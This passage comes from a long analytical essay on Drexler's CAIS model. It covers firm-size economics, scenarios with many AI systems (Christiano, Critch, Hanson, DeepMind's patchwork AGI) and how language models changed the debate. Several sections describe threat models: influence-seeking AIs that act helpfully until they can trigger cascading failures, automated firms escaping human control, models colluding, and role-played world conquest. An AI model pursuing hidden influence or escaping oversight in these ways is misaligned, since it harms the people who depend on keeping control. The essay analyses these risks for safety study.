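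Economists call the resulting choice "make versus buy". In Hanson's summary of their conclusion, firms do better to make things themselves when those things need close coordination with the firm's central decisions or are hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He noted that Drexler and his critics agreed that people can see and control the connections between services more easily than what happens inside them. They disagreed about whether efficiency would create large natural lumps, meaning sets of tasks that would cost much more if developers split them up. Ngo predicted one such lump when he claimed that services needing the same mental abilities would merge.

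### An example with ten tasks

Some invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose a project has ten tasks, each of which uses the result of the one before. A specialised service can do each task at a cost of 8. A general system does each at a cost of 10, since it is less well suited to any of them. The services also need nine hand-offs, each at a cost of *c*, which covers finding the next service, checking the result and any useful information lost on the way. The services are cheaper if

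10 · 8 + 9*c* < 10 · 10, which means *c* < 20/9, or about 2.2.

| Situation (invented) | Services are cheaper if |
|---|---|
| Ten tasks in a row, nine hand-offs | *c* is below about 2.2 |
| Every service has to deal with every other, 45 links | *c* is below about 0.44 |
| Nine hand-offs, and the general system's cost per task falls to 8.5 | *c* is below about 0.56 |
| Nine hand-offs, and the general system's cost per task falls to 8 | Never |

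The case with 45 links shows why closely coordinated work favours a single organisation. In the last two cases, broad training makes a general system about as good at each task as the specialists, which is roughly what Shah expected. Economics alone therefore doesn't settle the dispute, but it does show which costs somebody would have to measure. Neither Hanson nor the critics he was answering had figures for them.

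Hand-offs also won't all cost the same. Suppose one of the nine costs 6 and the others cost 1 each. Ten separate services then cost 80 + 6 + 8 = 94. If developers merge only the two tasks on either side of the expensive hand-off, and this raises the cost of those tasks from 8 to 9 each, the total is 64 + 18 + 8 = 90, which is less than the cost of either the ten services or the general system. Firms make some things and buy others for the same reason, so a mix of AI systems of many sizes would be unsurprising. The size of the largest ones matters most for safety.

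### A market for software

Drexler had applied Coase's question to software thirty years earlier. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed "agoric systems", named after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. Programs in these systems would pay each other for work, memory and processor time. For example, a program that needed a table for looking up data could call an agent program to choose one. The agent would compare the current prices of memory and processing, and could switch to another kind of table if prices changed. Hanson thought CAIS seemed to build on this idea.

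Miller and Drexler didn't want every piece of software to trade. For very small programs, the overhead of bargaining and keeping accounts would outweigh the benefits. At an intermediate size, bargaining would still involve too much overhead, but accounts would help with planning. Both would be worthwhile only for large programs. They expected small programs to group together into "firms", leaving "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

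They also saw that boundaries between programs slow things down. They proposed that the compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, merge separate components into one piece of code and remove the accounting overhead between them. Programmers would still get the benefits of working with separate components, but the running program would have fewer boundaries. This would be awkward for CAIS, because Drexler's later safety argument relies on people being able to inspect the boundaries in the system they use.

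Another passage in *Markets and Computation* closely resembles the 2019 report. Miller and Drexler suggested that human society may be the most intelligent system known, even though it typically has no goals of its own. People could judge its intelligence by the range of goals it can achieve for individuals, and by how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. By this measure, a market of programs could be highly intelligent without a will.

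The comparison McCluskey and Ngo had drawn between CAIS and nanofactories is less helpful on the economics. McCluskey wrote on Bayesian Investor that most nanotechnology developers would clearly prefer nanofactories, because they were safer and had few disadvantages. He found the incentives in AI less clear, because it was harder to tell whether developers would lose anything by avoiding unified agents.

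### Which limits on firms would apply to AI?

Miller and Drexler warned that a form of organisation that fails among people might work among programs, and vice versa. They noted, for instance, that a computer can copy a specialised program almost instantly. The warning is a problem for Hanson, because the costs that keep human firms small might not apply to AI.

Dai made this case four months after Hanson's review. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, accepted that firms stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. But he thought much of this cost arose because people want different things. Employees pursue their own interests, managers have to monitor them, and colleagues keep useful information to themselves. If all the workers were copies of an AI that reliably served the chief executive, almost all of these costs would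 disappear and the company could grow much larger. Looking only at efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. (Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, where he noted that the parts of an AI needn't have preferences of their own.)

In the comments, Shah found this quite compelling for aligned general AI. He didn't think it applied to CAIS, because services trained for different tasks would probably have some of the same conflicts of interest as people. Dai agreed, and took this as another reason to expect competition to push developers from services towards a general system. He also thought a self-modifying agent would improve faster than a collection of services with the same resources, because its research wouldn't be slowed by such conflicts.

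Shah pointed out that shared values wouldn't solve every problem large companies have. When he had worked in them, his difficulty was that any plan the company had was too large and complicated to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Dai replied that an AI company could use an arrangement Hanson had described elsewhere, in which each division works like a separate company and the chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. This is nearly the same as Williamson's selective intervention. Divisions have trouble trusting human managers to leave them alone, but AI copies with the same values might be able to trust one another. If Williamson was right about what limits firms, Dai's proposal would avoid that limit.

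But economists disagree about what limits firms. In *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, Klein (2010) prefers an explanation based on Ludwig von Mises's work. Roughly, a firm needs prices from outside markets to work out whether its activities are worth what they cost, and a firm that absorbed all of its markets would lose those prices. Shared values don't solve this problem. *Cores and Seams*, an essay on the future of firms, similarly argues that even an extremely intelligent planner who knew every price in history couldn't run the economy completely centrally.

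The same essay points out that firms could still become very large, citing the East India Company, which it says once governed a fifth of humanity and had an army that rivalled Britain's. This seems to me the biggest gap in Hanson's historical argument, because most firms can stay small while one becomes dangerously powerful.

Dai remained uncertain. He recalled Hanson saying that even people with perfectly matched values can coordinate quite poorly, but he couldn't find where Hanson had explained the other causes of poor coordination, and Hanson didn't answer when he asked.

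AI could also make markets cheaper to use. The business school IMD notes that an AI agent can find a supplier, negotiate terms, draft the contract and monitor delivery. In the ten-task example, this would lower *c* and favour the separate services. If AI lowers the costs of both markets and management, the result depends on which cost falls further. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects automated firms to benefit greatly from copying and merging AI workers, but he is only 25% sure that his description is roughly right.

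### Hanson's complaint about AI risk writers

Hanson complained that, too often, people who worry about AI risk treat the history of software and business as irrelevant and imagine AI as a "glorious new shiny unified thing". He said people had greatly overestimated how easy it would be to create huge firms, and that beginners make a similar mistake about large programs with little structure. He accepted that machine-learning systems have less visible structure than the systems they replaced, but thought it a vast exaggeration to conclude that much more capable systems would have little structure.

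One of McCluskey's remarks particularly annoyed Hanson. McCluskey had wondered whether people underestimate CAIS, as they often underestimate markets, because decentralised systems are hard to picture. McCluskey had little confidence in this explanation, partly because Yudkowsky and Bostrom didn't seem especially likely to underestimate markets. Hanson called it "crazy cultish" to give so much weight to how well two particular people resist bias.

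Hanson was right to object to that, but his wider complaint doesn't fit the critics very well. Shah also relied on a past pattern, the success of end-to-end training, though it was more recent and narrower than Hanson's. Dai's argument is the best answer because he took the economics of firms seriously and asked whether the cause of the pattern would still exist. If firms stay small mainly because people have conflicting interests, their history is a poor guide to an organisation made of copies of one AI, but Hanson's comparison is much stronger if the main reason is that planning and communication are difficult.

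### Making technology firms smaller

Hanson also had a suggestion for policy. If large AI companies are dangerous, he argued, then it should be a priority to remove the other things that encourage technology firms to be large. He listed four:

- incentives for companies to pool their patents
- the fixed costs of complying with regulation
- taxes and rules that apply to exchanges between firms but not within them
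- the lack of common-carrier rules in new network industries, which would require a network to serve all customers on similar terms

The ten-task example shows how such things can change the result. If *c* is 2, the services cost 98 and the general system costs 100. A tax of 0.5 on each hand-off between firms raises the services' cost to 102.5, so the general system is cheaper although the technology is the same. Fixed costs can also reverse the result. If *c* is 1, the services cost 89, but if ten separate firms each have to spend 2 on compliance, the total rises to 109, while a single firm with a general system pays 102. Safety rules can have the same effect, so anyone who wants both strict regulation and small AI companies may have to choose between them or find a way to reduce the cost for small firms.

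Shah expected existing institutions to keep preventing companies from gaining too much power, and he worried more about governments. Dai wasn't sure that competition law would be enough. As he understood it, the law forbids mergers that reduce competition, and two monopolies in different industries might be able to merge without reducing it. He also thought a country that put its whole economy under one AI might outcompete countries that refused.

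Hanson's proposal is also limited because a company's size doesn't determine the size of the AI systems it uses. A large company can run thousands of narrow services, so a government that broke it up might do little for the kind of safety Drexler wanted. Thousands of small companies can also rent the same general system, so their market could look competitive even though they all depended on one AI.

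## How does the services model differ from other scenarios with many AI systems?

Drexler's CAIS model describes how people build and use AI. People often call it a multipolar scenario, but that term describes who has power, meaning a future in which many AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. One government could run every AI service in a CAIS world, and a multipolar world could consist of ten rival unified agents instead of services. Several other well-known scenarios with many AI systems differ from Drexler's in what the systems are, who owns them, how fast things change and what goes wrong.

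### Dafoe's ecology of AI systems

Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Drexler's institute, suggested a more useful label. In *AI Governance* (2020), he contrasts a superintelligence perspective, in which one or a few AI agents vastly outperform everyone else, with an ecology perspective, in which a diverse population of AI systems spreads around the world. Some of these systems may resemble agents, and others may be more like services or corporations. (A third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity.)

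Dafoe gives two examples of the ecology perspective, Drexler's report and Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. He says Drexler expects many superhuman but narrow services and thinks they would be easier to build safely than an integrated agent. The word "narrow" accurately describes the services' tasks, but not necessarily the knowledge they use to perform them.

The two perspectives lead to different work. Someone who expects a single superintelligence should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. In an ecology, risk arises in many more situations, and existing institutions have more influence on what happens. Dafoe thinks the ecology perspective also makes it easier to see structural risks, which are harms that no one person or group could have prevented by being more careful. For example, the combustion engine led to urban sprawl and climate change, but it is hard to blame any particular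 engineer. Dai had a similar worry that developers of single services would disclaim responsibility.

### Emulated people

Hanson published *The Age of Em* in 2016, three years before Drexler's report. An em, or emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Hanson expected an economy of ems to double about every month. In Dafoe's summary, ems displace biological humans from the economy and compete until they live near subsistence, and there is no single moment at which a superintelligence takes over.

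Hanson's ems (emulated human brains) and Drexler's AI services could both fill a market with specialised workers, but an em is as much an agent as the person it copies. An employer could give an em a short job but couldn't assume that it had no interests beyond that job, whereas Drexler's AI translator has none. Hanson later defended CAIS, although his own scenario consists entirely of agents.

The two authors also worry about different things. Dafoe says the em world loses most of the things people value that don't help anyone compete, though he notes that Hanson tends not to emphasise this. He calls the general problem value erosion, in which competition pushes companies or countries to give up things they value, such as privacy or safety, to gain an advantage. The argument doesn't depend on ems, so it could also apply to companies that use services.

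### Christiano's gradual failure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued for a gradual takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how such a world could still go wrong. He doesn't mention Drexler, whose report had come out the same year. He assumes that people use AI widely, which he thinks is less likely the faster AI improves.

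In the first half of his story, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure. A police force can use trial and error to reduce *reported* crime, but it is harder to tell whether a policy has prevented crime. As AI improves, the gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime widens. Police could lower the figures by suppressing complaints, and companies could raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while, people would fix these problems by choosing better measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to fix without AI, which would itself be pursuing something measurable.

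This is a serious problem for CAIS, because a service can have strict limits on its time and resources and still pursue the wrong measure. But Ben Pace, who summarised the discussion of Christiano's post, stressed that the AI systems in the post's first half are not "narrow" or "non-agentic".

The second half is about systems that seek influence for themselves. Training might produce them by accident, and they would score well because good performance is a way to gain influence. They would behave helpfully until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a series of failures that people couldn't stop.

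Christiano partly agrees with Drexler. He says avoiding end-to-end training might help prevent influence-seeking, because people would understand their systems better. But once such behaviour exists, he thinks a "messy distributed world" gives it more opportunities to spread. CAIS might therefore make influence-seeking less likely to start but harder to contain.

### How Critch's companies escape control

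The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a failure that doesn't depend on any one system seeking power. His main example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is a "production web" of automated companies, which develops as follows:

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions.
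2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff by itself, and they let it. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so others follow.
3. Mostly automated firms can negotiate faster, and they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing come to supply one another with whatever they need. One of them develops a version of the software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers, who get generous retirement packages.
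4. Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records they relied on. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that the firms have harmed anyone.
5. Company boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them.
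6. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The software in the first step fits Drexler's idea of a service, and the engineering software in the third is an example of R&D automation. Later, the firms act on objectives that large, opaque networks acquired in training. Critch says these objectives amount loosely to maximising production, which Drexler would not call a bounded task.

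Drexler allows a service's client to be another program. For example, a factory's software could order 500 tonnes of steel from a steel company's software, which would fill the order and stop. If automated firms are one another's clients, orders like this can continue forever, even though each task is bounded and ends on time.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues even if someone disturbs part of it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much who performs each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people can also lead at different times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who worked on the idea with Critch, explained that we can learn more about these processes from roles such as producer and consumer than from the particular firms that fill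 them.

In the production web, competition keeps the process going. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and the ending is the same. In another version, regulators demand detailed reports from the firms, but some countries relax their rules and grow rich, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. In a fast version, automated trading organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150 and start covering the Earth with factories early in the second year. Making each AI system safer might not be enough to prevent these outcomes, so Critch also wants people to reduce the competitive pressure.

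Critch names several earlier writers with similar ideas, but not Drexler. One of them, Alexander, had imagined an "ascended economy" of companies that operate without humans. A reader who later reviewed Critch's post thought its main insight was already in Drexler's work, but that CAIS was "completely unreadable and so no one cared". The first claim is partly fair. Drexler warned about autonomous corporations and about agent-like behaviour arising from interactions between services, but he didn't work out step by step how competition might remove people from control.

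### Would the companies be misaligned?

Several researchers, including Christiano, objected in the comments that Critch's companies were simply misaligned with their owners. Christiano asked how the goal of benefiting the shareholders could disappear if every machine in a company had it. An automated chief executive that was aligned with the board would warn them about what was happening.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. At first, the automated chief executive would meet the board regularly to check that it was doing what they wanted. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell it to proceed without meetings, even if it warned of the risk. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but the boards would fail to reach an agreement. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting from what they want is a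 central example of misalignment. Critch and Christiano seem to have agreed on much of what could happen but disagreed about whether researchers should work mainly on the AI or on the agreement between the boards.

Drexler questioned in this discussion whether companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now. They try to raise the value of their shares, and they can do this in ways that hurt shareholders, such as polluting the place where they live or destroying a competitor they also own. An AI could therefore do exactly what a company asks and leave the shareholders worse off. The comment doesn't mention CAIS, but it supports Critch on this point and challenges the view that services are safe because they do what their clients ask.

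Christiano also thought that human control would cost too little to make a company uncompetitive. He gave the example of an owner who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000 times, he estimated, the owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. A simple formula gives an even smaller loss. If the economy grows by a factor *G*, and one owner's wealth grows at *r* times the average rate, that owner's share changes by a factor of

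*G*^(*r* − 1).

If growth is proportional to saving, *r* is 95/99, or about 0.96, and the owner keeps 69% of their original share. But if human control halves the growth rate, *r* is 0.5 and the owner keeps only 1%. In the earlier medical research example, slow human review halved the speed of a 75-day project. Critch's story is much more plausible if human control slows growth this much than if it slows growth as little as Christiano thought.

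Carl Shulman, another commenter, pointed out that governments might also step in, since a handful of powerful countries control most of the AI industry and would have every reason to prevent their own destruction, provided that their AI advisers told them the truth. Critch was less confident. He personally estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century from two or more cultures gradually loosening control of their technology, and at most a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. The reader who praised the post thought Critch overestimated how quickly companies adopt whatever is most efficient.

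### From companies to whole societies

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of argument beyond companies. They argue that small improvements in AI could gradually reduce human influence over the main systems of society until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. They assume only that current trends and incentives continue, and their argument doesn't require a sudden breakthrough or openly hostile AI. Earlier researchers had mostly studied AI's effects on these systems one at a time.

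Institutions have served people reasonably well so far, but this may depend on institutions needing people. In the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) suggests that workers gained from two centuries of new technology partly because economies and armies still needed them, and he warns that this may not last. A government that can collect taxes from automated companies and defend itself with automated weapons has less reason to listen to its citizens, even if every AI system it uses does what officials ask.

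Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing people from losing influence would take international coordination, extensive regulation and new ways to strengthen that influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption could fail if people noticed that they were losing influence and slowed down. In Critch's story they do notice, but too late, and countries that slow down alone end up worse off.

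### General intelligence from a network of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is closest to Drexler. It argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In its example, an agent producing a financial report has a second agent find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them, then writes the summary itself. The paper cites Drexler's report as a precedent and says he thought superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from modular, task-bounded services than from a single agent.

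This is a fair account of Drexler's forecast, but Tomašev and colleagues describe a different scenario. Drexler imagined people developing a service to meet a particular need and testing it before use. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about general ability that emerges without anyone planning it. It might accumulate slowly, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks, and people might not recognise it at first. They also think a group of agents could have motivations that its members don't share, whereas Drexler argued that a collection of AI systems need not behave like one agent.

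People also have different roles in the two networks. In Drexler's, they are the clients, who set objectives and judge results. In one version of the patchwork, the agents set the objectives and hire people for specialised or physical jobs.

Tomašev and colleagues expect many agents because the best general models cost too much for most jobs. They think common communication standards will make cooperation between agents cheaper, and so speed up the growth of the network. This resembles the earlier ten-task example, in which cheaper hand-offs favoured separate services. They also see an advantage in agents being copies of one model, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims, whereas Drexler worries that similar systems might collude.

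Their safety plan starts with rules for the market where agents trade. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and would have to put down a deposit before doing risky work. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for example, transactions suddenly surged. Overseers would look for tightly connected groups of agents that could together solve problems none of them could solve alone. These rules would add to the safety requirements for each agent, because testing agents separately doesn't establish that the network is safe. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the patchwork idea and identifies the same gap.

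Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, since people can regulate transactions more easily than an opaque mind. Drexler would probably agree. But they admit that safety checks could make agents slower and more expensive, letting less careful agents win customers. They propose safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for, though they say it is hard to estimate the risks of complex tasks in advance. There might also be too many decisions for people to check. Competition could therefore weaken the rules, much as it removes the boards' control in Critch's story.

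### What a defender of CAIS can say

A defender of CAIS can fairly say that Drexler warned against companies like the ones Critch describes. Drexler argued that good strategic decisions matter more than fast ones. If so, a board might not gain much by giving up its meetings. If services do bounded tasks without hidden long-term goals, they are also less likely to become the influence-seekers in the second half of Christiano's story.

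Services could also help governments notice a production web early, much as Shah had suggested for disruptive technologies, and design rules against it. Drexler wrote that many tasks require AI to act in the world, but these tasks are diverse and different systems can learn them in parallel. Regulators would therefore have many separate points to intervene.

The services model addresses accidents better than it addresses competition between countries. Drexler doesn't explain how countries that keep people in charge would avoid losing to those that don't, or who would enforce an agreement between them. He also doesn't clearly explain why powerful institutions would keep serving people they no longer needed. Limiting each service solves neither problem, because a country or company can combine bounded services to pursue an open-ended aim.

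| Scenario | Are the units agents? | Who owns or controls them? | How fast is change? | What goes wrong? | Does it mention Drexler's report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Some are, usually with bounded tasks | Left open; clients set the tasks | Possibly very fast, with no obvious limit | Misuse, disruption, or someone builds a dangerous agent | – |
| Hanson's ems | Yes, as much as people are | Ems work and compete much as people do | The economy doubles about every month | Competition removes much of what people value | No, it came out earlier |
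| Christiano | Yes, many of them | Companies and governments, at least in name | Gradual, though the end may be sudden | AI pursues poor measures, or seeks influence | No |
| Critch | Some are, but the process doesn't depend on which | Companies whose boards lose control | Years in the slow version, months in the fast one | Competition excludes people from control | No |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Yes, but none is an AGI alone | Many legal owners, under their proposed rules | Gradual or sudden | General ability emerges unnoticed and escapes oversight | Yes, as a precedent |

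## How did large language models change researchers' judgement of the report?

A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a large language model, which learns by predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Its successors could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code without anyone having built a separate system for each job. By 2023 OpenAI had released GPT-4, and the report's early readers could compare it with four years of events that hardly anyone, including Drexler, had expected.

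### Sharing the cost of automation

Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, still agreed with many parts of the report, perhaps even its core, but he thought it had missed foundation models. He read the report as describing a future in which developers train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, using as little computing power as each task allows. They start with the tasks that are cheapest to automate, and automation spreads gradually until it begins to speed up AI research itself. This might have made sense in 2018, when training budgets were tiny, but it would be extremely wasteful once a good model takes 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers instead train one model on broad data and then fine-tune it, giving it a little extra training for each task.

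Barnett acknowledged that Drexler might not have intended this picture. One commenter said the report didn't imply it, since Section 21 explains that a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge. Barnett replied that his point was that many tasks can share the costs of automation, not that AI systems will have broad knowledge of the world. In his own review of the report, also from 2023, Drexler wrote that he "had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services", which suggests that Barnett had read him roughly correctly.

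Barnett used two hypothetical cases to show why the difference matters. In the first, automating each task costs $1 trillion. In the second, a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it costs $1 billion per task. In billions of dollars, automating *n* tasks costs 1,000*n* in the first case and 999 + *n* in the second.

| Budget | Tasks automated with separate models | Tasks automated with a shared model |
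|---|---|---|
| $0.99 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| $1 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| $1.05 trillion | 1 | 51 |
| $2 trillion | 2 | 1,001 |

The first task costs the same in both cases. But an extra $50 billion pays for no more tasks in the first case and 50 more in the second, so the economy goes very quickly from almost no automation to a great deal.

The result depends on how much of the cost is shared. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, a budget of $2 trillion would automate three tasks, only one more than with separate models. Some commenters expected adaptation to be expensive. One called GPT broad but shallow and thought people would still need many independently developed tools for particular fields. Another expected large models to fall behind newly trained specialist models because of the work needed to keep them up to date. The objection about shallowness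 now looks weaker than the one about upkeep, because general models have improved a lot since.

Barnett didn't expect automation to arrive in a single jump either. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was more general than the last. He guessed that a model that could automate almost everything people do would need between 10⁵ and 10¹⁰ times as much training computation as one that could automate a few valuable tasks. At the low end of that range, he expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, but still not one much like "foom".

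He described the general model as one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted, but this is only partly right. A commenter quoted an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from hundreds of complicated improvements. Altman's account fits Hanson's view that innovation comes in many small pieces. The lumpiness was instead in the set of tasks that one model could perform, which is the kind of lumpiness Hanson thought Drexler's safety argument depended on.

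### A few suppliers

Barnett also concluded that a few companies would supply the models that everyone else adapts. Training the best model has a very high fixed cost, and he thought that a company with a model a hundred times behind the leader's would have effectively no customers. That cost has kept rising. Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025) write in *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* that the most advanced foundation models consume exponentially increasing amounts of electricity, advanced chips and other resources, which raises the question of who could pay for them.

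Barnett pointed out that none of this contradicts the report. One commenter remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole CAIS ecosystem on one floor of the offices of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But many readers had pictured something more like today's software industry, so this was a large change for them.

Another commenter asked who, in such a world, would find uses for the AI. Before foundation models the answer was obvious, because every business would get its own tools for its own purposes. The commenter now saw three possibilities and a problem with each:

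- The AI could look at the world and choose its own tasks, but it would then be hard to tell from the sovereign AI that CAIS was supposed to avoid.
- The company that made the AI could develop the products. It would need thousands of them, so it would either grow enormous or have the AI do most of the work.
- Other businesses could build products on a model they rent. This keeps the economy decentralised, but customers were already trying to make GPT-4 act autonomously, and criminals could rent the model too.

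The third arrangement is closest to Drexler's. The commenter worried that it would stay peaceful only if, for example, banks could use AI to detect fraud as easily as criminals could use it to commit fraud, but still preferred it to a world in which everyone trained their own AI, because the few companies supplying the models could check how customers used them.

### The same flaw everywhere

If most AI systems are modified versions of a few models, a fault in one of those models can spread to systems throughout the economy. Barnett thought this risk was roughly cancelled out because a few large developers are easier to control than many small ones.

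A commenter with an interest in distributed computing was less comfortable. Engineers expect parts to fail and add backups, but backups help only if they don't fail along with the original parts. The commenter imagined an army run by AI, in which a fault leads the system to stage a coup. Using several different AI systems might prevent this, but only if they didn't share the fault and different systems were available to buy.

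Drexler's argument about collusion also relies on varied critics that won't all take part in a deception. In his 2023 review, he answered that developers can make models diverse through training, fine-tuning and prompting. This works well for giving models different jobs, but it is less convincing as protection against faults they all inherited, because a critic fine-tuned from the same model as the planner may miss the same mistakes. One of Barnett's commenters suggested having one company's model check another's, but noted that models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, so even rival companies' systems may come to share faults.

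### Was GPT-4 a service?

Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. This started a long argument in the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. One commenter thought it was totally backwards to say that Drexler had forecast better than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had always expected a powerful AI to copy itself, the commenter argued, so the number of copies was not evidence for either forecast. More important, the copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, with no factions among them. Drexler had described a world of parts that people could combine like products, but the commenter saw "three big labs with three big foundation models".

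Barnett accepted that GPT-4's generality and lack of modularity counted against Drexler. But GPT-4 didn't plot or coordinate with its copies to achieve long-term goals, and he called it "just a bounded service, which is exactly what Drexler was talking about". The commenter answered that OpenAI sold GPT-4 as a service for business reasons, not because of its nature, and that the field was moving towards agents. The commenter proposed a bet, to be reassessed in two years.

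Barnett and the commenter were partly using "unified" in different senses. The unified system Drexler argued against in 2019 had lasting goals of its own. GPT-4 in 2023 did not, so Barnett was right on that point. But the commenter was right that the field had not become modular, which matters because Drexler wanted people to be able to test the parts separately.

Someone else warned against counting hits and misses at all, arguing that a forecaster deserves credit only for doing better than others did at the time. Barnett had also credited Drexler for his prediction about deep learning, but few people in 2019 would have bet against deep learning. Barnett agreed, and added that people rarely make predictions clear enough to score.

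### Drexler marks his own work

In his 2023 review, Drexler went through the report section by section, using summaries that ChatGPT had drafted. He concluded that his abstract model fitted the facts quite well, even though language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". Some of the reasons he gave for this conclusion are concessions.

| Section | Claim in 2019 | Drexler's comment in 2023 |
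|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI can separate learning from using what it has learned | Reinforced, since language models learn a great deal without acting |
| 10 | AI can improve AI without a self-modifying agent | Consistent with events so far; models already give feedback that helps to train other models |
| 12 | General agents offer no compelling value | They may be easier to reach than he had thought, and people will probably develop them |
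| 13 | A general agent is more complex than services | Significantly undercut, though not decisively |
| 22 | Machine learning can predict what people approve of | This has happened |
| 24 | Human oversight need not slow AI research | Not yet tested, because research had not become strongly recursive |

The most important concession concerns Section 13, where Drexler had argued that a single general system would need all the abilities of the services and would merely hide them. Language models showed that training can give one system very broad abilities without engineers designing each of them. Drexler still had other arguments against building agents, but he could no longer rely much on this one.

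His comment on Section 12 changes his position less than it appears to. He still considered a powerful unified agent strictly riskier and harder to develop than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused agents, and he knew of no persuasive argument for preferring it. He could hold that view while thinking a unified agent was easier to build than he once believed. But his forecast also depended on how many people would try to build one, and a smaller difference in difficulty would deter fewer of them.

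Language models learn from human writing, so they can imitate all kinds of people, including people who want power. Drexler found this "far from reassuring". A model without goals of its own can play the part of an AI with a plan for world conquest, and Drexler wrote that by doing so it in effect becomes such an AI. In 2019 he had mostly expected dangerous goals to come from a developer who chose them, but now a user's prompt might be enough to produce them.

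He was more hopeful about human approval. A system trying to serve people can use a language model to predict whether they would accept a planned action, and so learn that they object to forced brain surgery even if it makes them happy. This addresses the risk that an AI misunderstands its instructions, but not the risk that it understands the objection and has some reason to ignore it.

Drexler left out Sections 26 to 37, which he considered either outside his focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarise. These include his arguments about competitive pressure to hand over decisions and about preparing defences before anyone builds a hostile agent. He therefore did not answer Dai's question about where the time to prepare would come from, even though the ease of building agents had made it more pressing.

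The review ends with some expectations. Drexler thought that the most versatile services would interpret what people want and coordinate other models, and that they would come to work as "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". From outside, this is hard to distinguish from what Shah and Ngo had predicted. The remaining difference is inside the system, where Drexler expected separate models that people could monitor and replace. (He was developing this idea at the time as the open agency model.)

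### Does generality help specialisation?

Drexler's main reply to the success of general models was that "Generality facilitates specialization". A company that wants a legal assistant can now adapt a general model with legal documents, instructions and examples instead of starting from nothing. He expected adapted models to perform better, cost less and behave more reliably, and he cited research in which much smaller models trained for one task outperformed large language models.

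Barnett agreed that a general model is expensive to run, so a company will want to shrink it once it knows which task it needs the model for. He thought a fairly small model would be enough for translation, but an automated chief executive might have to be so general that shrinking it would be a mistake.

Suppose a general model does a job for 10 cents and a specialised one does it for 1 cent, but the specialised model costs $90,000 to make. It saves 9 cents per job, so a company has to do a million jobs to break even. If the general model's price falls to 2 cents, the saving is only 1 cent per job and the company has to do nine million. Specialised models therefore save money on common tasks but not on unusual ones, and as general models get cheaper, they become the better choice for more of the common tasks too.

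The slogan also leaves out a difference in safety. In 2019 a translation system was safe partly because it couldn't do much else. A general model told to translate may still be able to write malicious software, and a user who finds the right prompt may get it to do so. The same generality that makes it easy to turn a model into a translator also makes it easy to turn it into an agent.

One of Barnett's commenters proposed restoring the missing limits from outside the model. The commenter would split work into the smallest possible tasks and erase the model's memory after each. Ordinary code, written and checked by people, would keep control. A separate program would check whether each input resembled the training data. If it didn't, a simpler and more trusted system would take over, as happens in some self-driving cars. The proposal is much in the spirit of the report, but it would take discipline.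 The commenter admitted that isolation doesn't really work if a model can browse the web and read what other copies have left there.

### Verdicts since then

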